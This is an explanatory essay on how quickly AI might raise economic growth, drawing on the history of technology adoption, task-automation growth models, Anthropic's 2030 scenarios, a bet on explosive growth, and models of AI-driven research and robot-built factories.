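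Records of a technology's first use are often missing, so Comin and Hobijn (2008) inferred the starting date from the shape of later growth. Use of a new technology typically rises steeply at first and then more slowly, so a country whose curve is still steep when another's has flattened probably started later. In an earlier draft, they used this method to date the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

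The method assumes that every country's curve has the same underlying shape as the American one, and it gave usable results for only about two-thirds of country-technology pairs. Most of the rejected estimates implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented.

Newer technologies reached countries sooner after they were invented. In the draft, countries adopted a technology 4.3 years faster for each decade later it was invented, and this acceleration began long before the digital era. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito also found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* and found an average lag of 41 years. The table shows some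 of their estimates.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning machines | 1779 | 117 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Part of the decline may come from the data. The 4G figures end in 2023, 14 years after the first network opened, so no country could show a lag longer than that. They also count everyone who lives within range of a network, even people without a phone that can use it. Later inventions don't always spread faster. Kidney transplants and solar cells both date from 1954, but solar power took four times as long to reach the average country, probably because panels stayed expensive for decades.

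A country can get a technology early and still use it little. Fink and colleagues find that once developing economies have adopted a typical technology, they use it about half as intensively as rich economies do. Mobile networks are an exception, with coverage in developing economies that matches or exceeds coverage in rich ones. If AI spreads like the internet, it will reach nearly every country within a few years, but we could infer little from that about when it will change output or wages there.

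### Sudden jumps in technology

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden technological progress in history. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, since updated) examined 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of Atlantic crossings, and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record that has been rising by 2 units a year gains 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

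The researchers found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its earlier pace, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cables and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. About a third of the trends they studied contained at least one such jump. That share is an upper bound for technology in general, because they chose trends in which they expected to find jumps.

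Few of these jumps were sudden changes in what people could afford. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports an average of 4.6 jumps in each trend that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, compared with 0.7 in other trends. The *Great Eastern*, a ship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The first Atlantic telegraph cable, which failed after about a month, took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

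Some famous inventions produced no clear jump ahead of the existing trend. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 raised the amount of cotton a worker could clean to a level that the earlier trend would have reached in only 10 to 25 years, and people kept using other methods for at least sixty years. Penicillin didn't cause a sudden drop in American syphilis deaths or cases, partly because doctors already had an effective, though much more unpleasant, treatment.

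But Grace also found that growth sped up or slowed down sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of these at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden advance in AI would make further fast progress more likely, although the other lags could still be long.

### How far history can guide us

The ten cases in the comparative table are not independent. Aluminium makers depended on cheap electricity, the German dye industry developed the sulfa drugs that prepared doctors for penicillin, and solar cells and computer chips are both made mainly from silicon. With seven possible explanations and ten related cases, a pattern could easily fit by chance. The comparisons are more useful for ruling out simple explanations than for estimating how many years AI will take.

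The choice of episode also affects the forecast. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, thinks commentators rely too heavily on electrification, which brought large gains after a long delay. He would give equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which wasn't driven by radical new technology, and to the computer boom, which faded within about ten years. AI's gains could arrive late and last, as they did with electrification, or arrive late and fade quickly, as they did with computers.

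News travels much faster now, and people can try a new AI model on their phones the day it is released. This should shorten delays caused by ignorance, but not delays caused by waiting for existing equipment to wear out, as happened with steam-powered factories.

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes about AI's future often depend more on assumptions about history than on technical knowledge. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, accepts that each technology eventually levels off but expects a faster-improving one to follow, so that overall progress keeps accelerating. On that view, a table of individual technologies misses the larger trend. But the historian Henry Adams made a similar extrapolation in the 1900s, predicting from the growth of coal output that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

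### Where AI fits

The next table gives AI four rows because its features differ by kind of work. Lags are measured from 2020. The price lag is the same in all four rows because it measures the price of AI, not the price of what people make with it. The other entries describe AI as it is now, although some forecasters expect AI itself to remove several of these bottlenecks.

| Use of AI | Price | Majority use | Total output | Typical incomes | Cost share at the start | Drop-in? | Physical bottleneck | Institutional bottleneck | Distributional bottleneck |
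|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2 | n.d. | None clear | None clear | Coding roughly 57% of a release | For coding | Computing capacity | Review and release | Few so far |
| Office work | 2 | Most firms use it lightly or not at all after 6 | None clear | None clear | Cognitive labour 30% or more of GDP | Not yet | Computing capacity | Checking, reorganisation | Staff whose jobs are at risk |
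| Medicine | 2 | n.d. | n.d. | n.d. | No firm figure | For some advice | Trials, hands-on care | Licences, liability | Professions that can restrict entry |
| Physical goods | 2 | n.d. | None clear | None clear | No firm figure | No | Robots, materials, power, land | Permits | Owners of scarce land, local opponents |

Software most resembles cotton. Code, like yarn, has become much easier to produce, and the people who do the next steps now limit output. Developers can start using AI without new equipment, so adoption may well be as fast as it was for any input in the historical table. The direct effect on total output would still be small, because software is only about 2 percent of American GDP. Larger gains would have to come from what other industries do with the software.

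Office work makes up a far larger share of the economy, so it matters more for the forecasts of explosive growth. For now it looks more like what happened with computers, because the best models still make mistakes and firms have to decide who checks what. If models became as reliable as good employees, firms could adopt them with much less reorganisation. Even before that, new companies built around AI could take business from old ones, as the cotton mills did. They will probably do so quickly only if their advantage is as large as the early spinning mills' was.

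Penicillin is an encouraging precedent for AI in medicine, but an unusually favourable one, because doctors saw it work within days and patients needed only a short course of injections. A drug meant to prevent heart attacks over ten years would take much longer to test, however quickly AI designed it. AI that helps a doctor read a scan could spread sooner, because the doctor is already licensed and the hospital already has the scanner.

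Physical goods are likely to be the slowest to get cheaper. AI may quickly lower the cost of designing a house, but a builder still needs land, cement, permits and people or robots to build it. Similarly, after solar panels became cheap, developers still had to pay for the rest of the plant.

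## What growth models say about tasks AI does not yet do

However cheap AI gets, people still have to do the tasks it can't, such as reviewing code, examining patients and pouring concrete. How much these tasks hold back the economy depends on how soon machines take them over and how easily the rest of the economy can do without them. Economists have built growth models to estimate this effect, and in 2026 their forecasts for American growth over the next few decades ranged from barely above 2 percent a year to infinity.

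### When a machine takes over a task

The most detailed of these models comes from Jones and Tonetti, whose formula for free tasks takes the list of automated tasks as given. In their full model, firms decide for each task whether to use machines or people:

*Y*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ × *K*ᵢ + *h*ᵢ × *L*ᵢ

*Y*ᵢ is the output of task *i*, *K*ᵢ the number of machines working on it and *L*ᵢ the number of people. Each machine produces *m*ᵢ an hour and each person *h*ᵢ. If a machine rents for *c* an hour and a worker earns *w*, the firm uses machines whenever they cost less per unit:

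*c*/*m*ᵢ < *w*/*h*ᵢ

Suppose a worker earns $24 an hour and sorts 60 parcels an hour, so each parcel costs 40 cents. A sorting machine rents for $30 an hour. If it also sorts 60 parcels an hour, each costs 50 cents and the firm keeps the worker. Once the machine can sort 75, each parcel costs 40 cents either way, so switching then saves nothing. But if the machine sorts 150 parcels an hour ten years later, the cost has halved to 20 cents a parcel, while the worker would probably still sort about 60 an hour.

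Jones and Tonetti conclude that the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving and people mostly don't. A college graduate without a computer, they suggest, is probably not much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than one in 1950. Their equation for the growth of total factor productivity is

growth = *b* + *s*ₖ × *g*

Here *g* is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs, and *s*ₖ is capital's share of income. The term *b* covers people's improvement and all other sources of growth, such as better products. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, Jones and Tonetti estimate that *b* was at most −0.1 percent a year and *g* at least 3.6 percentage points. With capital earning 35 percent of income, these figures give the actual growth rate of about 1.2 percent.

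### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti also calculated what would have happened if firms had never given machines a new task after 1950. Private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023. Productivity would have risen by about 12 percent over those 73 years instead of 140 percent.

If no new tasks had been automated, machines would still have got better at the tasks they already did. But those tasks would have become so cheap that they took up hardly any spending, and further improvements would have saved almost nothing. In this calculation, capital's share of income falls to practically zero, whereas the actual share rose to 42 percent. Jones and Tonetti assume that inventors would have improved machines just as fast without the prospect of automating new tasks, but they acknowledge that research would probably have changed direction.

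The estimate depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is set at 0.3. In the model, σ has to be lower than the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, because firms can also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks.

### Dating automation with ChatGPT

No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to search the literature. For each industry, the tool first listed 100 or more essential tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed in 1950. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task in different years, and Jones and Tonetti averaged the results.

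By this measure, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. In a typical year they took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum for *g* falls from 3.6 to 0.1 points a year. The March draft doesn't give a figure for the growth lost to freezing automation in that case, and the claim that automation drove most productivity growth would then have little support.

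The lost growth also depends on σ. It is 57 percent when σ is 0.1 and 134 percent when σ is 0.5. The higher figure implies that productivity would have fallen for 73 years without new automation. That would require *b* to be −0.9 percent a year or lower, meaning that people got worse at their work or something else steadily reduced productivity. It seems more likely that σ is below 0.5 or that ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation.

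### Two simulated futures

To simulate the economy from 2020 onward, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Firms spend part of their output on finding new ideas, which improve machines much more than people. Better machines take over more tasks, in research as well as production. This raises output, which funds more research.

The first one continues the trends of American private business since 1950. In the March draft, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. For 75 years, the results are almost the same whether machines eventually take over every task or people always keep 3 percent of them.

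The second simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in computer manufacturing, where *g* is 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so that date marks where the model stops making sense. The simulation begins with growth of 4.2 percent in 2020. Actual American growth has been well below that, so any such acceleration would come later than in the simulation.

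Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect something in between. The figures have changed with each version:

| Version | Past productivity growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 | First simulation: extra income in 2060 | Second simulation: growth in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 draft | Essentially all | 19 percent | no figure |
| March 2026 draft | 87 percent | 13 percent | 9.6 percent |
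| May 2026 slides | no figure | 15 percent | 13 percent |

The May figures come from Jones's talk. Markus' Academy's summary of a February talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes only around half of past growth to automation, though it may define that share differently. The figures may have changed again in the version that the National Bureau of Economic Research issued on 23 November, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026).

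The distant future is even less certain than these revisions suggest. It depends on Φ (phi), which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. If Φ is below one and the population grows at rate *n*, the economy eventually grows at

Φ × *n* / (1 − Φ)

The March draft sets Φ at 0.95 in the first simulation. With population growth of 1 percent, economic growth would slowly climb to 19 percent a year. It would reach only 9 percent if Φ were 0.90, and it would explode if Φ were above one, as in the January draft. A small revision to Φ can therefore determine whether growth levels off or explodes, but it hardly affects the next few decades, because in either case the economy starts at 2 percent growth and speeds up slowly.

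### Inventors who aim at bottlenecks

A model fitted to decades of past data may miss what has changed in the last few years. Coey, responding to the January draft, points out that each new idea in the model improves machines at all tasks at once, whereas real inventors have strong reasons to work on the tasks that slow production down. The cotton industry supports this point, since the high pay of handloom weavers helped bring about the power loom, but inventors took almost 40 years to make a good one.

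Coey also proposes that the model include "digital workers", a stock of AI labour that grows with investment in AI. An AI agent that can do a whole task already counts as a machine in the model, so the new category wouldn't change much by itself. It would matter if firms could add digital workers much faster than other machines, or use them for tasks that no machine could do before.

In the model, either a machine or a person does each task. If AI instead helps electricians and nurses work faster, people will get better at the bottleneck tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose partly by introspection.

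AI could change how hard it is to find new ideas, too. Jones and Tonetti assume that research gets harder as knowledge accumulates, and they take the strength of this effect from earlier studies. Coey thinks AI may weaken it by helping scientists find and combine past work. In the model's notation, the effect has a value of −2. If AI changed this to −1, Φ in the first simulation would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4 and growth would eventually explode. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for how many years that takes, where *g*₀ is the initial growth rate:

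years to explosion = 1 / ((Φ − 1) × *g*₀)

If growth started at 2 percent, the explosion would still be more than a century away. Coey's objection therefore weakens the model's long-run results more than its forecast for the next few decades, unless AI changes several of these numbers at once.

Coey concedes that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build. The March draft, which came out later the same month, doesn't discuss these points, although its second simulation allows for much faster progress in machines.

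Capable robots could matter more than any of these changes. Jones and Tonetti think some tasks will probably need people for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. If general-purpose robots could do such work by the early 2030s, human labour would no longer be the weak link, and the low elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) would hold back growth much less. Energy, materials and the capacity to build robots would then limit growth.

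### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers only the period up to 2030. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, and its co-authors used the company's model Claude as a research and writing assistant. Jones has been a paid Anthropic employee since 30 June 2026, on leave from Stanford, according to a note to *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), a Chinese translation of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Anthropic approached him after he had finished that article, and he and Tonetti had released their January and March drafts before he took the job.

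Korinek and colleagues divide workers into those in cognitive occupations (managers, professionals, and sales and office staff) and everyone else. In their model, AI can do only cognitive tasks. For each scenario, they choose how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it saves per task, how often it replaces people instead of assisting them, and how many new tasks appear for people. They treat each performance of a task separately, so a firm may review some contracts with AI and others without it. They set σ at 0.5.

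The table shows the results for 2030. The growth and wage figures for the middle scenario come from Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*.

| | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6 percent higher | 8.3 percent higher | 32 percent higher |
| GDP growth | Less than half a point faster | About twice the normal rate | 15 percent a year |
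| Wages in cognitive occupations | Slightly lower than without AI | Stall | 11.5 percent lower than without AI |
| Wages in other occupations | Slightly higher than without AI | Rise | 34 percent higher than without AI |
| Labour's share of income | Falls | Falls | Falls from 60 to 45 percent |
| Jobs | Unemployment up 0.1 points | Cognitive employment down 4 percent | Nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed |

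The scenarios hardly differ until after 2027, so the small effects on jobs to date are consistent with all three. Korinek and colleagues don't say how likely each one is. They surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. Putting the median answers into the model gives results close to the substantial scenario.

The extreme scenario seems to conflict with Jones's work with Tonetti. They calculate in their March draft that output would rise by only 18 percent if machines took over all cognitive work with unlimited productivity, affecting a third of GDP. In the extreme scenario, AI does less than half of cognitive work, yet GDP is 32 percent higher. One reason for the difference is that displaced workers in the scenarios look for jobs in other occupations and investors add capital. If all the freed workers and machines moved to the remaining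 tasks, the 18 percent gain would become about 78 percent. The remaining tasks also limit output less in the Anthropic paper because its σ is higher.

### Who gets the extra output

In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, but labour's share of it falls from 60 to 45 percent, so total labour income is about 1 percent lower. The extra output goes to the owners of capital. Electricians and care workers earn much more, while people in cognitive occupations earn less or lose their jobs.

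This split depends on how easily the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues explain that in standard models firms can always build more machines in the long run. Competition then brings the return on capital back to normal, and workers receive the gains as higher wages. Before 2030, firms can't add capital quickly enough for this to happen. The harder capital is to add, the more its owners earn and the less wages rise. Allen explains Engels' pause by the same mechanism, and in Britain capital took until about 1850 to catch up.

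A shortage of capital would probably also reduce the gain in output, since AI needs chips, buildings and power. The model has only one kind of capital, so it can't represent an economy with plenty of office buildings but too few memory chips.

The model also makes changing jobs easier than it often is. A displaced accountant may take a long time to find work as an electrician, but then earns an electrician's full wage immediately. The model leaves out the fall in demand when people who lose their jobs spend less, which can put others out of work. Korinek and colleagues also exclude rapid progress in robotics, which could raise output further while eliminating some of the jobs that displaced workers move into.

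### Five conditions for explosive growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas agree with technologists that AI's abilities are growing explosively, but they don't expect the economy to do the same. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), written in a personal capacity, they call growth above 10 percent a year "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, close to Anthropic's substantial scenario. At that rate, output would be roughly 50 to 60 percent higher after ten years, compared with 22 percent at the usual 2 percent.

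Nolan lists five conditions that Moll thinks an AI growth explosion would have to meet:

1. Automation spreads through the economy far faster than it ever has.
2. People keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap.
3. There is enough demand to absorb all the new output.
4. No major cyber incident involving AI disrupts trust and investment.
5. AI begins to improve itself through automated research.

Early evidence on the spread of automation is mixed. Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, found that 56.1 percent of the firms it follows were paying for AI tools in August 2026, but the share had risen by only 0.4 percentage points in a month. Some of these firms may also use the tools very little.

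Computers give some reason to doubt the second condition. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, their share of American income has fallen from about 4.3 percent in the dot-com boom to 3.0 percent. If the share of income spent on AI's output shrinks in the same way, further improvements in AI will add less and less to GDP.

The Anthropic model assumes that customers buy everything the economy can produce, so its extreme scenario is not evidence that demand would keep up with supply. But the scenario does cast doubt on whether explosive growth requires automated research. Faster innovation adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030 in all three scenarios, yet GDP grows by 15 percent a year in the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues say they probably underestimate the effect of innovation, because they omit some of the feedback between research and automation.

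Moll suspects that people in the AI industry expect explosive growth because they extrapolate from their own work to the whole economy. He compares them to the German industrialists who overestimated the damage from losing Russian gas in 2022. Energy can be vital to a chemical plant and still make up a small share of national costs. The comparison is weaker if AI can do most cognitive work, which accounts for a far larger share of the economy than gas did.

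### A bet on 15 percent

Moll has also bet money on this view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms, which the parties agreed in August, a few weeks before the essay appeared. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if American real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its previous peak, which must be at least a year old. Because growth is measured from the previous peak, a rebound from a deep recession does not count. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics one day count AI systems.

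MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. The others staked $50,000 against $200,000 from Andrew Ho, who took Moll's side. Imas is not part of the bet. At these odds, someone would expect to make money betting on explosive growth if they think its probability is above 20 percent, and betting against it if they think the probability is lower. We can't tell from the stakes how far either side's estimate is from 20 percent.

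Even in very optimistic models, growth is close to or below the threshold for MacAskill to win the bet. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15 percent a year by 2030. If the population grew by half a percent, GDP per person would rise by about 14.4 percent, which is slightly too little, though MacAskill's side would have three more years to win. In the May version of Jones and Tonetti's computer-sector simulation, growth is 7.3 percent in 2030 and doesn't reach 13 percent until 2040. MacAskill would therefore lose the bet even if income in that economy eventually became infinite.

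## Whether AI could remove the constraints on its own effects

After spinning was mechanised and aluminium became cheap, people still had to design power looms and find better alloys, which took decades. AI might do this kind of work itself. If it can improve its own software, run robots that build factories and work out how each firm should reorganise, the lags of earlier shocks may be a poor guide to future ones, because many of those lags depended on how fast people could work and learn.

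### How Britain came to depend less on land

Economies have escaped a major bottleneck before. In pre-industrial England, land grew food for workers, feed for draught animals and wood for fuel, so it limited almost everything people made. Bouscasse and colleagues describe English output with this equation:

*Y* = *A* × *Z*^α × *K*^β × *L*^(1−α−β)

*Y* is output, *A* is productivity, and *Z*, *K* and *L* are the amounts of land, capital and labour. The exponent α (alpha) is land's weight in production. Because land is fixed, a high α means extra workers and equipment add less and less to output.

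Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that α, the weight of land in production, fell from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 in 1860. Doubling both labour and capital on the same land would have raised output by 38 percent at the old weight and 64 percent at the new one. The evidence comes mainly from rents, which rose only modestly after 1760 even though population and capital grew very fast, which should have made land scarce and expensive. Explaining the rise in wages takes productivity growth of 16 percent a decade after 1800 if α is held at its old level, but only 5 percent if it is allowed to fall.

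They attribute the change mainly to coal, which supplied energy without using much land. The table shows their figures, in petajoules, for energy use in England and Wales.

| Year | Coal | All other sources | Coal's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1560 | 7 | 58 | 11 percent |
| 1700 | 84 | 85 | 50 percent |
| 1750 | 141 | 90 | 61 percent |
| 1800 | 409 | 108 | 79 percent |
| 1850 | 1,689 | 146 | 92 percent |

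The model doesn't include coal directly, so it can't show how much of the change coal caused. Britain also imported raw cotton grown on American land instead of its own. The escape from the land constraint was slow. Coal already supplied half of Britain's energy in 1700, but land's weight in production took a century, from 1760 to 1860, to fall by about half.

### Could AI do the same for labour?

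Labour is now the hardest input for rich economies to increase, and AI could make output less dependent on it. American workers receive about 53 percent of business output as pay. If that is labour's weight in the equation, doubling everything except labour would raise output by about 39 percent, almost the same as the gain from doubling everything except land in England before 1760. If AI cut labour's weight to 5 percent, doubling everything else would raise output by 93 percent, so the economy could grow almost as fast as firms could add machines.

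Labour's share has been falling, but the decline doesn't clearly point to AI. The share was 65 percent in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put it at 53.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.9 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. GDN Online attributes the long decline to forces such as weaker unions and globalisation. Early figures are also unreliable. The first estimate for the start of 2026 was 54.1 percent, which statisticians later cut to 53.7. Over the whole period the share fell by about 1.6 percentage points a decade, compared with 2.5 points a decade for land's weight in England.

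A better test would measure how much labour goes into producing AI, including making chips, building data centres and running power stations. If that amount stays large, AI can't grow independently of the workforce, however many office tasks it does.

Physical work may keep the economy dependent on people for longer. The economist Pascual Restrepo modelled an economy in which computers can eventually do every essential task, and found that labour's share of income approaches zero. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds physical tasks that take far more computing power to automate than cognitive ones. In the paper's example, machines take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92, and labour receives half of all income between those dates.

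The 80-year gap depends on Bara's assumption that computing power grows by 22 percent a year. If it grew 4.6-fold a year, as the world's capacity for running AI agents recently did, computers would take over the physical work in about 12 years. No one knows whether chipmakers and power companies could keep up that pace for so long, or whether robots are limited mainly by a lack of computing power.

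English landowners' rents rose modestly while the economy grew much faster. If labour becomes as replaceable as land did, wages could likewise rise little while total output multiplies. In Restrepo's model, wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Typical incomes would then depend on who owns the machines and how governments tax them.

### AI that improves AI

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion", in which machines would design ever better machines. The modern version of this idea concerns software, because a developer can put an improved AI system to work on research immediately, whereas a chip factory takes years to build.

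Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, explain when this feedback would accelerate progress. They start from an equation that economists use for research:

rate of improvement in *A* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) shows how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once, and β now measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers. *E* is then proportional to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if

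*r* = λ/β > 1

*r* is the number of times software quality doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research input. If *r* is 1.5, doubling the input makes the software 2.8 times better. Developers can then run 2.8 times as many automated researchers, which is more than the doubling that produced the improvement. If *r* is below one, each improvement adds too few researchers to offset the growing difficulty of the next one, and progress slows.

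Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* for three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues use the averages of their figures, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months. The table compares the result with two hypothetical cases in which β is 1.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for nine doublings |
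|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 24 percent shorter | 17 months |
| 1.0 | Same length | 3.4 years |
| 0.7 | 23 percent longer | 9 years |

In the top row, progress is more than ten times faster after 17 months than at the start. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The estimates of *r* are too uncertain to show which row is right. For two of the three research areas, the 90 percent interval includes values below one, and in one case it goes down to 0.38. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers, which is a rough guide to how much work went into AI. Their data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on more chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including them could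 make *r* higher.

AI doesn't yet do all the research, either. Anthropic estimates that by August 2026 AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI could replace expert researchers at today's running costs, OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

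### Scarce chips and slow experiments

Research has weak links too. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, analyzes research tasks with the same kind of model that Jones and Tonetti use for the economy, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. At that value, unlimited free AI that could do half the tasks would make research about six times more productive. If it could do 90 percent, research would be about 370 times more productive, but people would still have to do the other 10 percent.

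For the acceleration to continue in this model, AI must learn to do more of the tasks, or the work left to people will slow progress. AI must also need less computing power to run, because a fixed number of chips would otherwise have to cover more and more work. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for gains in ability and 1.07 for gains in efficiency, and both must exceed one for progress to keep accelerating. The efficiency estimate barely does, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

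Tadepalli ran the model many times with different plausible values, and progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of the runs. That share rose from zero in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency gains to 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest, so the 49 percent mostly reflects uncertainty about efficiency. It may also be too high as a forecast, because the model leaves out the chips that developers need for training and experiments.

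The dispute is mainly about those chips. A million automated researchers can propose a million changes to a model, but testing those changes takes chips. If tests have to grow in step with the largest AI models to be informative, a fixed stock of chips would stop the loop, according to work by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu that Chan and colleagues cite. More efficient software wouldn't solve this, because it would reduce the computing power needed for a given test but also make the largest models larger. If researchers can learn enough from small tests, the stock of chips is a much looser limit. They already predict some results this way, but nobody has shown how well it would work at much larger scales.

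The time each round of improvement takes is another limit. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI systems that double the speed of computers in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, after which speed would be infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this requires the time for each round to shrink towards zero. If every round takes at least some fixed time, AI can still improve faster and faster, but it can't become infinitely capable by a particular date.

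Training a leading model can take three months or more. By the ninth doubling in the top row of the table, software quality would be doubling about every two weeks. If improvements arrived only with newly trained models, each new model would need to provide about six doublings to keep up. Developers can also improve existing models without retraining them from scratch, and more efficient training would shorten the wait. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either can go.

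Governments could slow the loop. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities can increase in a given period, or requiring safety measures before developers continue. Such a law would mainly need to cover a few companies and large data centres, so it could be easier to enforce than a rule for every office that uses AI. But inspectors would need access to research that companies now do in private.

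### Robots that build factories

Better software doesn't produce more houses or power stations by itself. The next step in the argument is an "industrial explosion", in which robots would build more robots and factories, along with the mines and power plants these need, as in Aschenbrenner's forecast. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought use the term, as does *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses three phases: AI first directs human workers, then machines build more machines without human labour, and eventually machines build products atom by atom.

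MacAskill and Moorhouse give a simple example. Suppose a set of automated factories can build an equal number of new ones in two years, and owners use 75 percent of them for this. The number of factories then grows by 75 percent every two years and doubles about every 2.5 years. If construction takes *T* years and owners use a fraction *f* of the factories to build more, the general formula is

doubling time = *T* × ln 2 / ln(1 + *f*)

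| Construction time | Share used to build more factories | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 75 percent | 1.2 years | 75 percent |
| 2 years | 75 percent | 2.5 years | 32 percent |
| 2 years | 25 percent | 6.2 years | 12 percent |
| 5 years | 75 percent | 6.2 years | 12 percent |

MacAskill and Moorhouse's two-year construction time is plausible if nobody has to wait for permits. They report that high-tech factories and power plants take about one to three years to build, and that Tesla finished its Shanghai factory in ten months. Robots could work day and night, but builders would still have to wait for concrete to harden and for parts to arrive.

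Power could take longer, because American power projects typically start operating more than five years after developers first request a grid connection. With a five-year cycle, growth in the example falls from 32 to 12 percent a year. Factories could avoid some of the wait by building their own power plants, much as Pakistani firms put solar panels on their roofs.

Mines also take years to open, but industry could still double in less time than that. If a mine takes three years to build and industry doubles every year, companies can start enough mines today for an industry eight times as large. They then have to commit much of their labour and equipment long before they get any ore. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that using solar power to increase the world's energy use a hundredfold would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times the known and estimated deposits. On their figures,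 those deposits would be enough for about five doublings of energy use. They expect miners to use poorer ore or engineers to need less copper.

Robot production also starts from a very small base. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that output of humanoid robots in 2025 was perhaps 10,000. Reaching a billion a year would take almost 17 doublings, or more than eight years even if output doubles every six months.

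Investors would have a strong reason to fund this growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that a $100,000 robot works five times as many hours as an employee who earns $50,000 a year. It would do $250,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself within six months. But that calculation uses today's wages. As robots spread, the price of their work would fall, and late investors would earn much less than early ones, as happened in cotton spinning.

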